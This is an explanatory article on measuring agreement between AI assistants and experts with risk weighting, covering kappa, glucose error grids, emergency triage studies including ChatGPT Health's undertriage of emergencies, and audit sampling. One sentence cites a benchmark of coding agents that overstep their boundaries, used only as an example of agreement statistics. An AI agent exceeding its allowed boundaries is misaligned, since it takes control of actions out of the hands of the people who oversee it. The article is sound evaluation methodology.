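# Risk-weighted agreement between AI suggestions and expert judgment

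## What agreement, stakes and risk buckets mean

Risk-weighted agreement measures how closely an AI assistant's suggestions match the decisions of qualified people, counting a mismatch on a dangerous case more heavily than one on a harmless case. Organisations make this kind of comparison before they let an assistant work with less human review. They take a sample of cases, compare the assistant's suggestion with the expert's decision in each, and count the matches. If the assistant matched the expert in 95% of cases, the organisation must still decide whether the assistant may act alone and, if so, on which cases.

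The *agreement rate* is the share of reviewed cases in which the AI's suggestion matches the expert's final decision. The *expert's final decision* is the one a qualified person makes and is accountable for. It is the standard for judging the AI's suggestions, but it can be wrong. A *risk bucket* is a group of cases in which a mistake on any one would do about the same amount of harm. In a clinic's inbox, requests to renew a skin cream might form one bucket and messages about chest pain another.

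Mistakes also differ in direction. In a *false reassurance* the AI treats a dangerous case as safe, and in a *false alarm* it treats a safe case as dangerous. The two rarely do equal harm. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* (Haimerl and Reich, 2025) gives the example of cancer screening, where a false alarm brings fear and further tests, perhaps a biopsy, while a missed tumour can grow and become fatal. Haimerl and Reich reviewed the 30 most recent eligible papers on medical machine learning as of November 2022 and found only one that weighted errors by their consequences.

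### How 95% agreement can miss every serious case

Suppose a clinic receives 100 messages, and a doctor judges 95 of them routine and five serious. An assistant that answers "routine" to every message agrees with the doctor 95% of the time, but gives false reassurance on all five serious ones.

Medical statisticians know well that a high rate of agreement can hide a failure to distinguish between cases. Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, compares two invented observers with a third, who says "yes" to 20 subjects in 100. One of the two makes real distinctions between subjects and the other always says "no", yet both agree with the third observer 80% of the time. Kocak, Klontzas and colleagues, in *Evaluation metrics in medical imaging AI*, warn of the same problem in image-reading software, where a model that always predicts the most common class looks deceptively accurate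 if that class far outnumbers the rest.

The usual remedy is kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It compares the agreement that two raters reached with the agreement they would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by multiplying the two raters' frequencies for each answer and adding the products. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is its maximum possible value.

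In the clinic, the assistant says "routine" with frequency 1.00 and the doctor with frequency 0.95, so chance alone gives 1.00 × 0.95 = 0.95 agreement on that answer. On "serious" it gives 0 × 0.05 = 0. Expected agreement is therefore 0.95, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.95 - 0.95}{1 - 0.95} = 0$$

This result does not depend on the number 95. An assistant that always gives the same answer matches the doctor as often as the doctor gives that answer. Its expected agreement is the same, so its kappa is 0 for any mix of cases.

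So kappa detects an assistant that calls every message routine without reading it, but it does not account for harm. The table compares that assistant with two others that do read the messages. All three agree with the doctor on 95 messages in 100. The last row comes from a batch in which the doctor found eight serious messages instead of five.

| Assistant | Both say serious | False reassurances | False alarms | Both say routine | Agreement | Kappa |
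|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "routine" | 0 | 5 | 0 | 95 | 95% | 0 |
| Warns too often | 4 | 1 | 4 | 91 | 95% | 0.59 |
| Warns too seldom | 4 | 4 | 1 | 91 | 95% | 0.59 |

The assistant that warns too seldom missed half of the serious messages, while the one that warns too often missed one in five. Their kappas are identical because the formula treats the two raters alike. Swapping the doctor's and the assistant's ratings turns every false alarm into a false reassurance but leaves kappa unchanged.

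### Why kappa falls when one answer is rare

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one of the answers is rare. This matters most for the cases that evaluators worry about.

Bland shows why with a small model. Two observers each judge a case correctly with probability $q$, whatever the case, and a share $p$ of the cases truly belongs to the first of two categories. Kappa then comes to

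$$\kappa = \frac{p(1-p)}{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2} + p(1-p)}$$

If both observers are right 95% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong, and so agree, in 90.5% of cases, whatever the share of serious cases. Yet kappa is 0.81 when half the cases are serious, 0.45 when one in twenty is, and 0.14 when one in a hundred is, even though the observers' skill stays the same. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* attributes this problem to how kappa defines chance agreement. Two raters may call most cases positive because they correctly recognize that most are, but kappa counts much of that agreement as chance.

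A low kappa on rare answers can reflect real disagreement about those answers. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a study in which two veterinary eye specialists decided whether dogs were fit for breeding. On 60 left eyes they agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.18. Rearranging the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, while keeping the seven disagreements, raised kappa to 0.77. The rarity of "no" therefore lowered kappa, but in the real data the specialists also agreed on only one "no" and differed on seven eyes. Agreement calculated separately for each answer was 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no". If "no" is the answer that protects the puppies, a breeder should care about the 22%, which the overall figure of 88% does not show.

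Evaluations of AI systems now run into the same problem. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, compared AI judges with human annotators. The judge Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 on violations that involved reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two other kinds, which were rare in some of the tasks. The paper attributes the low values largely to this rarity. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports 78.6% exact agreement but a kappa of −0.11 on one rating, again because nearly all the ratings fell into one category.

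When violations are rare, a few cases can change kappa a lot, but a negative value is still informative. Suppose two raters agree on "no violation" in 95 cases and disagree on five others. Their kappa can be negative only if there is no case that both call a violation. That is a poor result for anyone who wants an AI judge to find violations, however high the raw agreement.

It is sensible to publish the whole table. For cases where no accepted standard of truth exists, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends reporting the two-by-two table with separate agreement figures for positive and negative results, each with its confidence interval. It adds that overall agreement and kappa can both mislead.

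### Sampling weight and stakes weight

An evaluator has to review enough serious cases to learn anything about them. If 5% of messages are serious, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten. Drawing more heavily from the dangerous bucket provides more serious cases, but the sample then no longer resembles the inbox. As Bland points out, this raises kappa even when the observers are the same. In his model, their kappa would rise from 0.45 to 0.81 if serious cases made up half of the sample instead of 5%. The plain agreement rate also shifts whenever the assistant does better in one bucket than in another.

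The *sampling weight* corrects this. It is the number of cases in the population that one sampled case represents, which equals one divided by that case's chance of being drawn. If an evaluator reviews 100 messages out of 500, each represents five.

The *stakes weight* sets how much a disagreement on a case counts, based on the harm a mistake would do. People confuse it with the sampling weight because both are multipliers on a case, but the sampling weight reflects how someone drew the sample, while the stakes weight is a judgment about harm that reasonable people can dispute. The two also tend to move in opposite directions, since a heavily sampled dangerous case has a small sampling weight and a large stakes weight.

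Risk-weighted agreement uses both. It is one minus the harm-weighted sum of disagreements, divided by the largest value that sum could take:

$$A_R = 1 - \frac{\sum_i s_i\, w_i\, d_i}{\sum_i s_i\, w_i}$$

The sums run over the reviewed cases. Case $i$ has sampling weight $s_i$ and stakes weight $w_i$, and $d_i$ is 1 if the AI's suggestion and the expert's final decision differ and 0 if they match. The denominator is what the numerator would be if the two differed on every case, so $A_R$ runs from 0 to 1. If all the weights are equal, $A_R$ is the plain agreement rate.

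If a mistake on a serious message counts 50 times as much as a mistake on a routine one, the three clinic assistants now get different scores. The doctor reviewed every message, so all the sampling weights are 1. The always-routine assistant scores 1 − 250/345, or 28%. The one that warns too often scores 84%, and the one that warns too seldom scores 59%.

Sampling weights matter when the reviewer sees only part of the inbox. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 messages in a month and sorts them by topic into two buckets.

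| | Low-stakes bucket | High-stakes bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the month | 9,500 | 500 |
| Messages reviewed | 100 | 100 |
| Sampling weight | 95 | 5 |
| Stakes weight | 1 | 50 |
| Disagreements found | 2 | 10 |

In the raw sample, the assistant agreed with the doctor on 188 of 200 messages, or 94%. That rate doesn't account for the mix of messages in the inbox or the harm a disagreement could cause. With sampling weights alone, the disagreements represent 2 × 95 + 10 × 5 = 240 messages in the month, so the agreement rate is 97.6%. With both sampling and stakes weights, the numerator is 2 × 95 × 1 + 10 × 5 × 50 = 2,690 and the denominator is 9,500 × 1 + 500 × 50 = 34,500. Risk-weighted agreement is 1 − 2,690/34,500, or 92.2%. Using the stakes weights without the sampling weights would give 90.2%.

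The result is an average of the two buckets' agreement rates, 98% and 90%, in which the high-stakes bucket counts for 72% of the average. A larger stakes weight moves the figure towards 90% but never below it. With a stakes weight of 10 it would be 95.2%, and with 100 it would be 91.3%. Whatever the weights, a reader who sees only the combined figure cannot recover the 90%, so a report has to give each bucket's rate as well.

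### Where the formula comes from, and who picks the weights

This practice draws on several fields rather than a single founding paper. The plain proportion of agreement is the oldest part. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews the many extensions of Cohen's correction, including *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968), which gave each kind of disagreement its own weight. The lecture notes *Measurement in Health and Disease* define the weighted proportion of agreement as one minus the weighted sum of disagreements divided by its largest possible value, which is the formula above without the sampling weights. The sampling weights come from survey statistics, and auditors have a tradition of checking most closely where the most is at stake. The rule that risk is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity comes from the safety engineering of medical devices.

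The closest published method is in *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models* (Wiggerthale, Haimerl and Reich, 2026). It scores a model by taking the largest risk the model could cause, subtracting the risk it is expected to cause, and dividing by the largest. Like the two weights, it keeps frequency and harm separate. In the paper's worked example, software sorts chest X-rays from an emergency department into normal, pneumonia and tuberculosis, with real-world shares of about 90%, 10% and 1%. The paper uses five severity scores from 0.1 to 1,000, each ten times the one below. Reading tuberculosis as normal scores 1,000, and reading a normal image as tuberculosis scores 10. Multiplied by how often each situation arises, these become 10 and 9, so the two errors carry almost the same risk, which neither frequency nor severity would show alone.

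The weighting also changed how the models compared. Two had nearly the same plain accuracy (77.3% and 76.9%) but risk-based scores of 0.853 and 0.777.

To test how much the exact weights matter, Wiggerthale and colleagues multiplied their error weights by random noise 1,000 times. With moderate noise, the same model came first every time. In a separate test, they changed the balance between two particular errors, and the best model became the worst once false pneumonia alarms weighed roughly four times as much as missed pneumonia. Random variation in the weights therefore matters less than systematic disagreement about which error is worse. Such disagreements are easy to find, and even the spacing of the levels is a choice. Wiggerthale and colleagues step by tens, while the medical benchmark *First, do NOHARM* (2025) weighs mild, moderate and severe harm at 1, 8 and 24. Someone who picks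 the weights after seeing the data can usually find a set that makes the assistant look good. *Measurement in Health and Disease* advises fixing the weights beforehand and stating them with the result.

### Three claims that people rest on an agreement rate

When an organisation announces that its AI assistant agrees with experts 95% of the time, people may take this to mean that the assistant decides as experts do, that it decides correctly, or that its suggestions in a given risk bucket can be trusted without review. The 95% figure supports these three claims to very different degrees.

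Agreement with experts is direct evidence that an AI decides as they do, provided there is a baseline for comparison. Experts also disagree with each other, so the natural baseline is how often one expert matches another. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) made this comparison for diagnoses and found that the kappas between the language model DeepSeek-V3 and individual experts overlapped completely with those between pairs of experts. But the paper concludes that kappa is too coarse to distinguish reliably between models, in which case a weaker model might have shown the same overlap.

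Expert judgment is also least consistent where the stakes are highest. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) measured how much mental health experts differed when they rated AI responses. They differed most on suicide and self-harm, with mean deviations of 0.598 and 0.566 points on the rating scale, and least on ADHD, at 0.461. The paper suggests that clinicians tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how directive an AI should be. An evaluator who gives suicide cases the largest stakes weight therefore multiplies the disagreements whose meaning is least certain. This is a good reason to have more than one expert decide those cases, but not to lower their weight.

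An AI's agreement with an expert does not establish that its decision is correct. The FDA guidance states, "Two tests could agree and both be wrong." Disagreement does not prove that the AI made the mistake, either. When a test is compared with something less than the best available method of finding the truth, FDA does not accept "sensitivity" and "specificity", the standard terms for accuracy on sick and healthy patients. Manufacturers must instead call the results of the same calculations "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement".

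Showing that a decision was correct requires evidence beyond the AI's suggestion and the expert's judgment, such as what later happened to the patient, or *adjudication*, a further expert's ruling on which of two differing decisions was better. Adjudicating only the disagreements misses every case where the AI and the expert made the same mistake. One design that FDA describes uses the best available method to check all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then corrects the estimates for the different rates of checking.

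Organisations need to decide whether an AI can be trusted without review in a given risk bucket, and an overall agreement rate is weak evidence for that decision. The relevant figure is the error rate within the bucket, with an upper bound to allow for chance, since 100 reviewed cases with no errors are still compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. The tolerable rate depends on how much harm an error could do, so an assistant may be ready to handle skin cream renewals without review but far from ready to handle chest pain.

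Somebody must also be able to tell which cases belong in a bucket before the decision is made. The always-routine assistant is right on all 95 messages that the doctor called routine, but no clinic can send it only those messages, because separating them from the other five is the decision the assistant is supposed to make. A bucket is useful for handing over decisions only if something other than the answer determines which cases belong in it, such as the drug requested, the sum of money involved or the symptom the patient mentions.

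## Glucose meters and emergency triage: giving each kind of disagreement a cost

Giving a whole bucket one stakes weight counts every mistake in it as equally bad, which is too coarse for many decisions. If someone is having a heart attack, advice to see a doctor tomorrow is bad, but advice to rest for a fortnight is worse. To tell such mistakes apart, an evaluator needs a cost for each combination of AI suggestion and expert decision. Medical researchers have drawn up such costs since the 1980s, first for home glucose meters and later for the nurses who sort patients in emergency departments.

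### Two glucose readings, both 40 too high

A glucose meter estimates the sugar in a drop of blood. Researchers check its accuracy by comparing its reading with a laboratory measurement of the patient's blood. Clarke, Cox and colleagues (1987), in *Evaluating clinical accuracy of systems for self-monitoring of blood glucose*, objected that most such studies reported accuracy in ways that might be of little clinical use. An error harms the patient if it leads to the wrong treatment, and that depends on more than the size of the error.

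They proposed the error grid, a chart with the laboratory value along the bottom and the meter's value up the side. Each pair of readings is one point on the chart, and its zone depends on what would happen if the patient acted on the meter. *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo* describes the five zones:

- A: the meter is within 20% of the laboratory value.
- B: the error is larger, but would not lead to a wrong treatment.
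- C: the patient would treat a problem that does not exist.
- D: the meter shows a healthy value while the true one is too high or too low, so the patient does nothing.
- E: the meter shows high glucose when it is low, or the reverse, so the patient takes the opposite of the right treatment.

Take two patients whose meters both read 40 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) too high.

| | First patient | Second patient |
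|---|---|---|
| Laboratory value | 250 | 50 |
| Meter value | 290 | 90 |
| Right treatment | Insulin, or exercise and less food | Sugar, at once |
| Treatment if the patient trusts the meter | Insulin, or exercise and less food | None |
| Clarke zone | A | D |

The first patient has high glucose on either reading and would treat it in much the same way, though the insulin dose may differ a little. The second patient is in danger. Glucose below 54 mg/dL requires immediate action, according to the laboratory-medicine magazine CLN, but the meter reading gives this patient no reason to act.

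A purely numerical standard can miss this difference. The international standard for meters, ISO 15197:2013, requires 95% of readings to fall within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory value when that value is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% of it above 100. The first patient's meter is off by 16% and the second's by 40 mg/dL, so both readings fail. Kovatchev, Wakeman and Breton (2014) point out in *Computing the Surveillance Error Grid Analysis* that this standard counts every reading outside the limits the same, whatever its consequences.

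### Asking clinicians what an error would cost

Later teams used surveys to draw their zones. For the consensus grid that Parkes and colleagues published in 2000, 100 diabetes specialists assigned errors to one of five categories of risk. Of the readings from 152 patients, 98.6% were clinically acceptable on the new grid for type 1 diabetes, compared with 95% on the traditional grid. The readings were the same, so the difference came only from how the grids classified the risk of each error.

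Klonoff, Lias and colleagues (2014), in *The surveillance error grid*, wrote that both grids rested on old medical practice. They produced a replacement with the US Food and Drug Administration and several professional bodies, and surveyed 206 clinicians.

The survey, described by Kovatchev and colleagues, is a good model for eliciting stakes weights. It used four imaginary patients, two with type 1 diabetes and two with type 2. Each clinician considered two of them, which gave 412 responses. For each patient, the clinician wrote down the range of glucose values that called for each of five actions: emergency treatment for low glucose, sugar by mouth, no action, insulin or exercise and less food, and emergency treatment for high glucose. The clinician then rated the risk of acting on the meter reading when the true value called for a different action, from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme). The developers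 averaged the answers into a risk score for each of 337,561 pairs of readings.

The clinicians judged what it would mean to do nothing when a patient needs sugar, which is much closer to the decisions they make at work than rating an error of 40 mg/dL. An organisation that wants stakes weights for an AI assistant can ask its experts the same sort of question, such as how bad it would be to send home a patient they would have admitted.

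Klonoff and colleagues found no significant differences between clinicians who treat adults and those who treat children, or among four types of clinician. Clinicians in the United States put some boundaries in slightly different places from clinicians elsewhere, but the panel thought the differences too small to justify separate grids. Groups can match on average while their members disagree, and individual clinicians' boundaries differed enough that averaging turned the sharp lines between zones into almost continuous shading. Anyone using the average score as a weight also needs the spread of answers, because an average of 2 could mean that everybody answered 2 or that half answered 0 and half answered 4.

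A device can have frequent errors and still be rated as no risk on the finished grid. Kovatchev and colleagues applied the grid to readings from test strips that researchers had exposed to heat and humidity. The original experiment had found errors of up to 33 mg/dL. The damaged strips read higher than undamaged ones in 159 of 160 comparisons, but all 160 pairs fell in the no-risk zone.

It also separates readings that are too high from those that are too low. A meter that reads too high can lead patients to let their glucose drop too far, and one that reads too low can lead them to let it rise. In a test of three hospital meters, two from the same manufacturer mostly made errors that risked high glucose, and about 7% of their readings fell outside the no-risk zone. The third mostly made errors that risked low glucose, and 20.5% of its readings fell outside that zone. Researchers still report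 results in this form. In *A Comparison of the Interstitial and Blood Glucose Responses* (2026), only five of 901 pairs carried a moderate risk, and in four of those the sensor had read too low.

Risk ratings that suit one group of patients may not suit another. Children with congenital hyperinsulinism make too much insulin, and their main danger is low glucose. *The hypoglycaemia error grid* surveyed the UK consultants who regularly treat the condition at the two specialist centres. The consultants rated possible errors from no risk to severe risk, and the researchers averaged the ratings over 10,000 combinations of readings. Risk ratings also need revising as technology changes. For *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix* (2024), 89 experts redrew the 2014 grid, partly because the common grids do not reflect the accuracy of continuous glucose sensors.

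Machine learning researchers have used these clinical judgments to score software. *Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks* looks up each pair of predicted and true values in the 2014 grid and averages the risk scores. A model with a small average error can score badly if its errors occur where patients would act on them.

### Ordered urgency levels and weighted kappa

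Emergency triage is closer to what AI assistants do, because the answer is a category. A nurse puts each arriving patient into one of several urgency levels, often five, and the level determines how soon a doctor sees the patient. Two raters may differ by one level or by four, and plain kappa counts these disagreements equally.

Cohen's weighted kappa of 1968 gives each kind of disagreement its own penalty:

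$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of patients whom the expert put in level $i$ and the AI in level $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, calculated as for plain kappa. The penalty $v_{ij}$ is zero when the two agree. Linear weights set it to how many levels apart the two answers are, $|i-j|$, and quadratic weights set it to the square of that distance, $(i-j)^2$.

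Suppose an expert and an AI assistant each sort the same 100 patients into three levels.

| Expert's final decision | AI: emergency | AI: urgent | AI: routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Urgent | 1 | 24 | 5 | 30 |
| Routine | 0 | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| Total | 7 | 30 | 63 | 100 |

They agree on 87 patients, differ by one level on 12, and differ by two levels on one. With the same totals, chance would produce, on average, 42 one-level differences and 10.5 two-level differences.

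| Weights | Penalty for one level | Penalty for two levels | Observed sum | Sum expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain kappa) | 1 | 1 | 13 | 52.5 | 0.75 |
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 14 | 63 | 0.78 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 4 | 16 | 84 | 0.81 |

Kappa rises because most of the disagreements are small, and penalizing large disagreements more heavily makes the small ones count for relatively less.

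As with plain kappa, swapping the two raters changes none of these figures. This assistant rated nine patients too low and four too high, and it missed four of the ten emergencies. If a second assistant's table for another 100 patients were this one with the assistant and expert swapped, that assistant would have rated four patients too low and nine too high and missed one of seven emergencies, but its three kappas would be the same.

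Risk-weighted agreement can separate the two assistants if the cost depends on both answers. Write $a_i$ for the AI's suggestion on case $i$, $b_i$ for the expert's final decision and $c(a_i, b_i)$ for the cost of that combination, with zero for a match:

$$A_R = 1 - \frac{\sum_i s_i\, c(a_i, b_i)}{\sum_i s_i\, \max_a c(a, b_i)}$$

The denominator is again the largest value the sum could take, which is now reached when every case gets the worst possible suggestion. If all mistakes on a case have the same cost, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

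The following costs are invented, but the pattern is one that many clinicians would recognise.

| Expert's final decision | AI: emergency | AI: urgent | AI: routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Urgent | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Routine | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With every sampling weight equal to 1, the total cost of the first assistant's disagreements is 3 × 10 + 1 × 50 + 5 × 5 + 1 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 109. The worst possible total is 10 × 50 + 30 × 5 + 60 × 2 = 770, so the first assistant's risk-weighted agreement is 86%. The second assistant's total is 35 out of a possible 626, so its risk-weighted agreement is 94%.

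### What happened when triage researchers changed the weights

Triage researchers noticed that their choice of weights made agreement look better than it was. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, argued that weighted kappa greatly understates disagreements of one level. With quadratic weights on a five-level scale, a one-level disagreement gets one sixteenth of the penalty for a four-level disagreement, the largest possible. Very ill and non-urgent patients are also rare in many triage studies, so the extreme disagreements that would lower kappa hardly ever occur.

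Van der Wulp and van Stel, in *Adjusting weighted kappa for severity of mistriage decreases reported reliability*, considered that existing schemes penalized mistriage too lightly. They built a triage-weighted kappa with penalties based on the severity of the mistake. Reported reliability fell substantially under the new weights.

*Evaluating implementation of the Emergency Severity Index in a Belgian hospital* illustrates how much the choice of weights can change kappa. Researchers trained nurses in a triage scale and compared their answers on paper cases with the reference answers. The nurses matched the reference in 77.5% of cases. For the same set of answers, plain kappa was 0.72, linear 0.84, quadratic 0.92 and triage-weighted 0.79. If a hospital reported only the quadratic figure, its nurses' triage would look nearly perfect.

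Quadratic weights remain common in studies of AI. In *Multi-Large Language Model Orchestrated Severity Assessment of Clinical Records (MOSAIC)*, Del Castillo Suero, Vermillet and colleagues (2026) had groups of language models sort synthetic diabetes patients into four tiers of severity. They compared the tiers with three established scoring systems and found quadratic-weighted kappas of 0.597, 0.534 and 0.320. They interpreted these with the usual labels, in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". But the Belgian nurses' answers would be "substantial" under triage weights and "almost perfect" under quadratic ones, so readers need to know the weights to make much of a label.

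The kappas also don't show which way the models erred, so a reader has to use the paper's tier counts to find out. The models that ran on local hardware put 14.5% of patients in the most severe tier, while one scoring system put 4.1% there and another put 18.1%.

### ChatGPT Health's triage advice

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that gives health advice, including how soon to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days of the launch, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Their results are a good example of how errors that are off by the same number of triage levels can differ greatly in harm.

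The team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory values and vital signs. Three physicians independently assigned each of the 60 vignettes to one of four triage levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90. They accepted a single level for half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half. The team then submitted each vignette in 16 variants, which produced 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, added or removed obstacles such as a lack of insurance, and added or removed remarks such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious.

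The vignettes with a single correct level gave these results:

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Responses that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| Doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

Overall, 66% of these responses matched. Of the 64 responses to emergencies, 33 advised a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours, one level too low. Of the 128 responses to people who could have stayed at home, 83 were too urgent, mostly by one level, and none sent the person to an emergency department. Linear and quadratic weights give an emergency rated one level too low the same penalty as a sore throat rated one level too high.

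In this sample, a missed emergency must be more than about 2.5 times as bad as needlessly urgent advice (83 divided by 33) for missed emergencies to outweigh needlessly urgent advice in the total. But the vignettes do not reflect what people actually ask. If ChatGPT Health received 50 questions from people who could stay at home for each emergency, and made errors at the rates above, it would give about 32 people needlessly urgent advice for every 0.52 emergencies it missed. A missed emergency would then have to be about 63 times as bad. Many clinicians would still accept that ratio for a patient who may stop breathing, but it is a far stronger claim than 2.5, and an evaluator who leaves out the sampling weights will not notice that they have to make it.

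Overall accuracy also rose without a fall in the most dangerous errors. When the message included laboratory values and other findings, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9%, mainly because ChatGPT Health sent fewer healthy people to the doctor. The share of emergencies it rated as less urgent than they were went from 46.9% to 56.2%. That increase could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that its triage of emergencies improved.

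Where the physicians accepted two levels, 96% of responses fell within the acceptable range. Within that range, ChatGPT Health leaned towards the less urgent option. When both "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department" were acceptable, it chose the first 72.7% of the time. A scoring rule that accepts either answer gives full marks for this. That may be fair for each case, but a clinic would want to know about a steady lean towards waiting.

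Some failures lay outside the scored triage advice. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health advised care within 24 to 48 hours in all 32 responses, which the physicians accepted. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses to the version with symptoms only, but in none of the 16 responses to the version that added normal test results. Triage agreement was 100% for both versions, so a cost table could include the missing banner only if someone had recorded it separately.

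The headline result, that ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of emergencies, comes from 64 responses to only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. The tool undertriaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in five of 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and found no undertriage in 128 responses. Pooling all the emergencies would lower the rate to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the tool fails real patients, because both depend on which emergencies the team wrote, and sixteen variants of one asthma attack amount to little more than one case.

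The test does establish that ChatGPT Health could recognise the warning signs of a particular emergency and still repeatedly advise waiting. In the asthma case, it noted the rising carbon dioxide in the patient's blood and then explained it away. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* (2026) quotes Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School as saying that language models are "least safe at the clinical extremes". The textbook emergencies suggest a narrower conclusion, because the tool handled emergencies well when the diagnosis itself meant an emergency, and badly when the urgency depended on how the patient's condition was developing.

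The prompt also made ChatGPT Health choose one of four levels. In ordinary conversation, it might have told the asthma patient to see a doctor tomorrow but call an ambulance if the breathing got worse, which is safer advice than the level alone. But real users leave out symptoms and misapply advice, so Ramaswamy and colleagues regard their vignettes as a lenient test.

### High agreement beside missed high-risk cases

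Newer models have done better on triage questions, but some still miss high-risk cases even when their weighted kappas are high. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compared three newer models on respiratory questions, with 150 responses from each.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference level | 77.3% | 70.7% | 63.3% |
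| Weighted kappa | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| High-risk responses rated too low | 4 of 50 (8%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 11 of 50 (22%) |

All three kappas count as "almost perfect", even though Grok 4.1 rated more than a fifth of the high-risk responses too low. ChatGPT-5.5 was clearly the safest of the three, but its four errors in 50 high-risk responses are compatible with a true error rate of up to 17%, even if the responses were independent. The cases differ from those in the ChatGPT Health test, so comparing the two sets of results cannot show how much the models improved in between.

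In that comparison the model that agreed most was also the safest, but this is not always the case. An older study, *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* (2023), compared symptom checkers and two versions of ChatGPT with emergency physicians on 37 patients. ChatGPT 4.0 agreed with the physicians most often, on 28 patients, but gave unsafe advice on eight and was too cautious on one. The symptom checker Ada agreed on only 23, but its advice was unsafe on five and too cautious on nine.

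Which of the two is better depends on how much worse an unsafe recommendation is than an overcautious one. If it is $k$ times as bad, ChatGPT 4.0's weighted error total is $8k + 1$ and Ada's is $5k + 9$, so Ada does better when $k$ exceeds 8/3, or about 2.7. The two differ by only three patients in unsafe advice, far too few to choose a product by, but the same calculation would apply to 3,700 patients.

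### Are stakes weights too subjective to use?

A sceptic can object that risk weighting replaces a count with an opinion. Anyone can check how often an AI matched the expert, but the claim that one mistake is 50 times as bad as another is someone's judgment. Much in the history of error grids and triage supports this objection. The Parkes grid cut the share of readings classed as unacceptable by more than two thirds without any change to the meters, and the Belgian nurses' kappa ranged from 0.72 to 0.92 depending on the weights.

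The scores in the 2014 grid are risks as clinicians perceive them, and surveying many clinicians does not turn their opinion into a measurement. Kovatchev and colleagues used expert opinion because a wrong reading leads only occasionally to a wrong treatment, which they acknowledge, as patients also draw on experience and circumstances. *Challenges in the validation of triage systems at emergency departments* argues that triage research should move from consensus to testing decision rules against a reference standard. Researchers could test weights in a similar way by following patients whom triage had rated too low and recording their outcomes. The grid surveys also asked clinicians rather than the patients who bear the risk, and patients might have answered differently.

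For these reasons, no set of weights should be treated as a fact. Equal weights are also a choice, and an organisation makes that choice when it reports a plain agreement rate, even if nobody there discussed it. In the ChatGPT Health test, equal weights treat the 83 needlessly urgent recommendations as two and a half times as serious, in total, as the 33 missed emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues call undertriage the more consequential error, and few emergency physicians would disagree. Quadratic weights aren't neutral either, because they assume that harm grows with the square of the distance between levels, and that it does so equally in both directions.

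Many decisions do not need an exact weight, which is the stronger reply to the sceptic. To prefer Ada to ChatGPT 4.0 on those 37 patients, a clinic only has to believe that unsafe advice is at least 2.7 times as bad as overcautious advice. People who disagree over whether the figure is 20 or 50 can probably agree on that. If the break-even point falls within the range that experts dispute, the result depends on the choice of weights. The evaluator should then publish the cost table and the spread of the experts' answers, so that readers with different views can redo the calculation.

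## Financial audits: drawing the sample in proportion to what is at stake

With a cost table, an evaluator can score a disagreement once an expert has reviewed the case, but the evaluator still has to choose which cases the expert reviews. Financial auditors face the same choice when a company has thousands of invoices. An error in a large invoice usually distorts the accounts more than an error in a small one, so many auditors use *monetary unit sampling*, in which they sample dollars instead of invoices.

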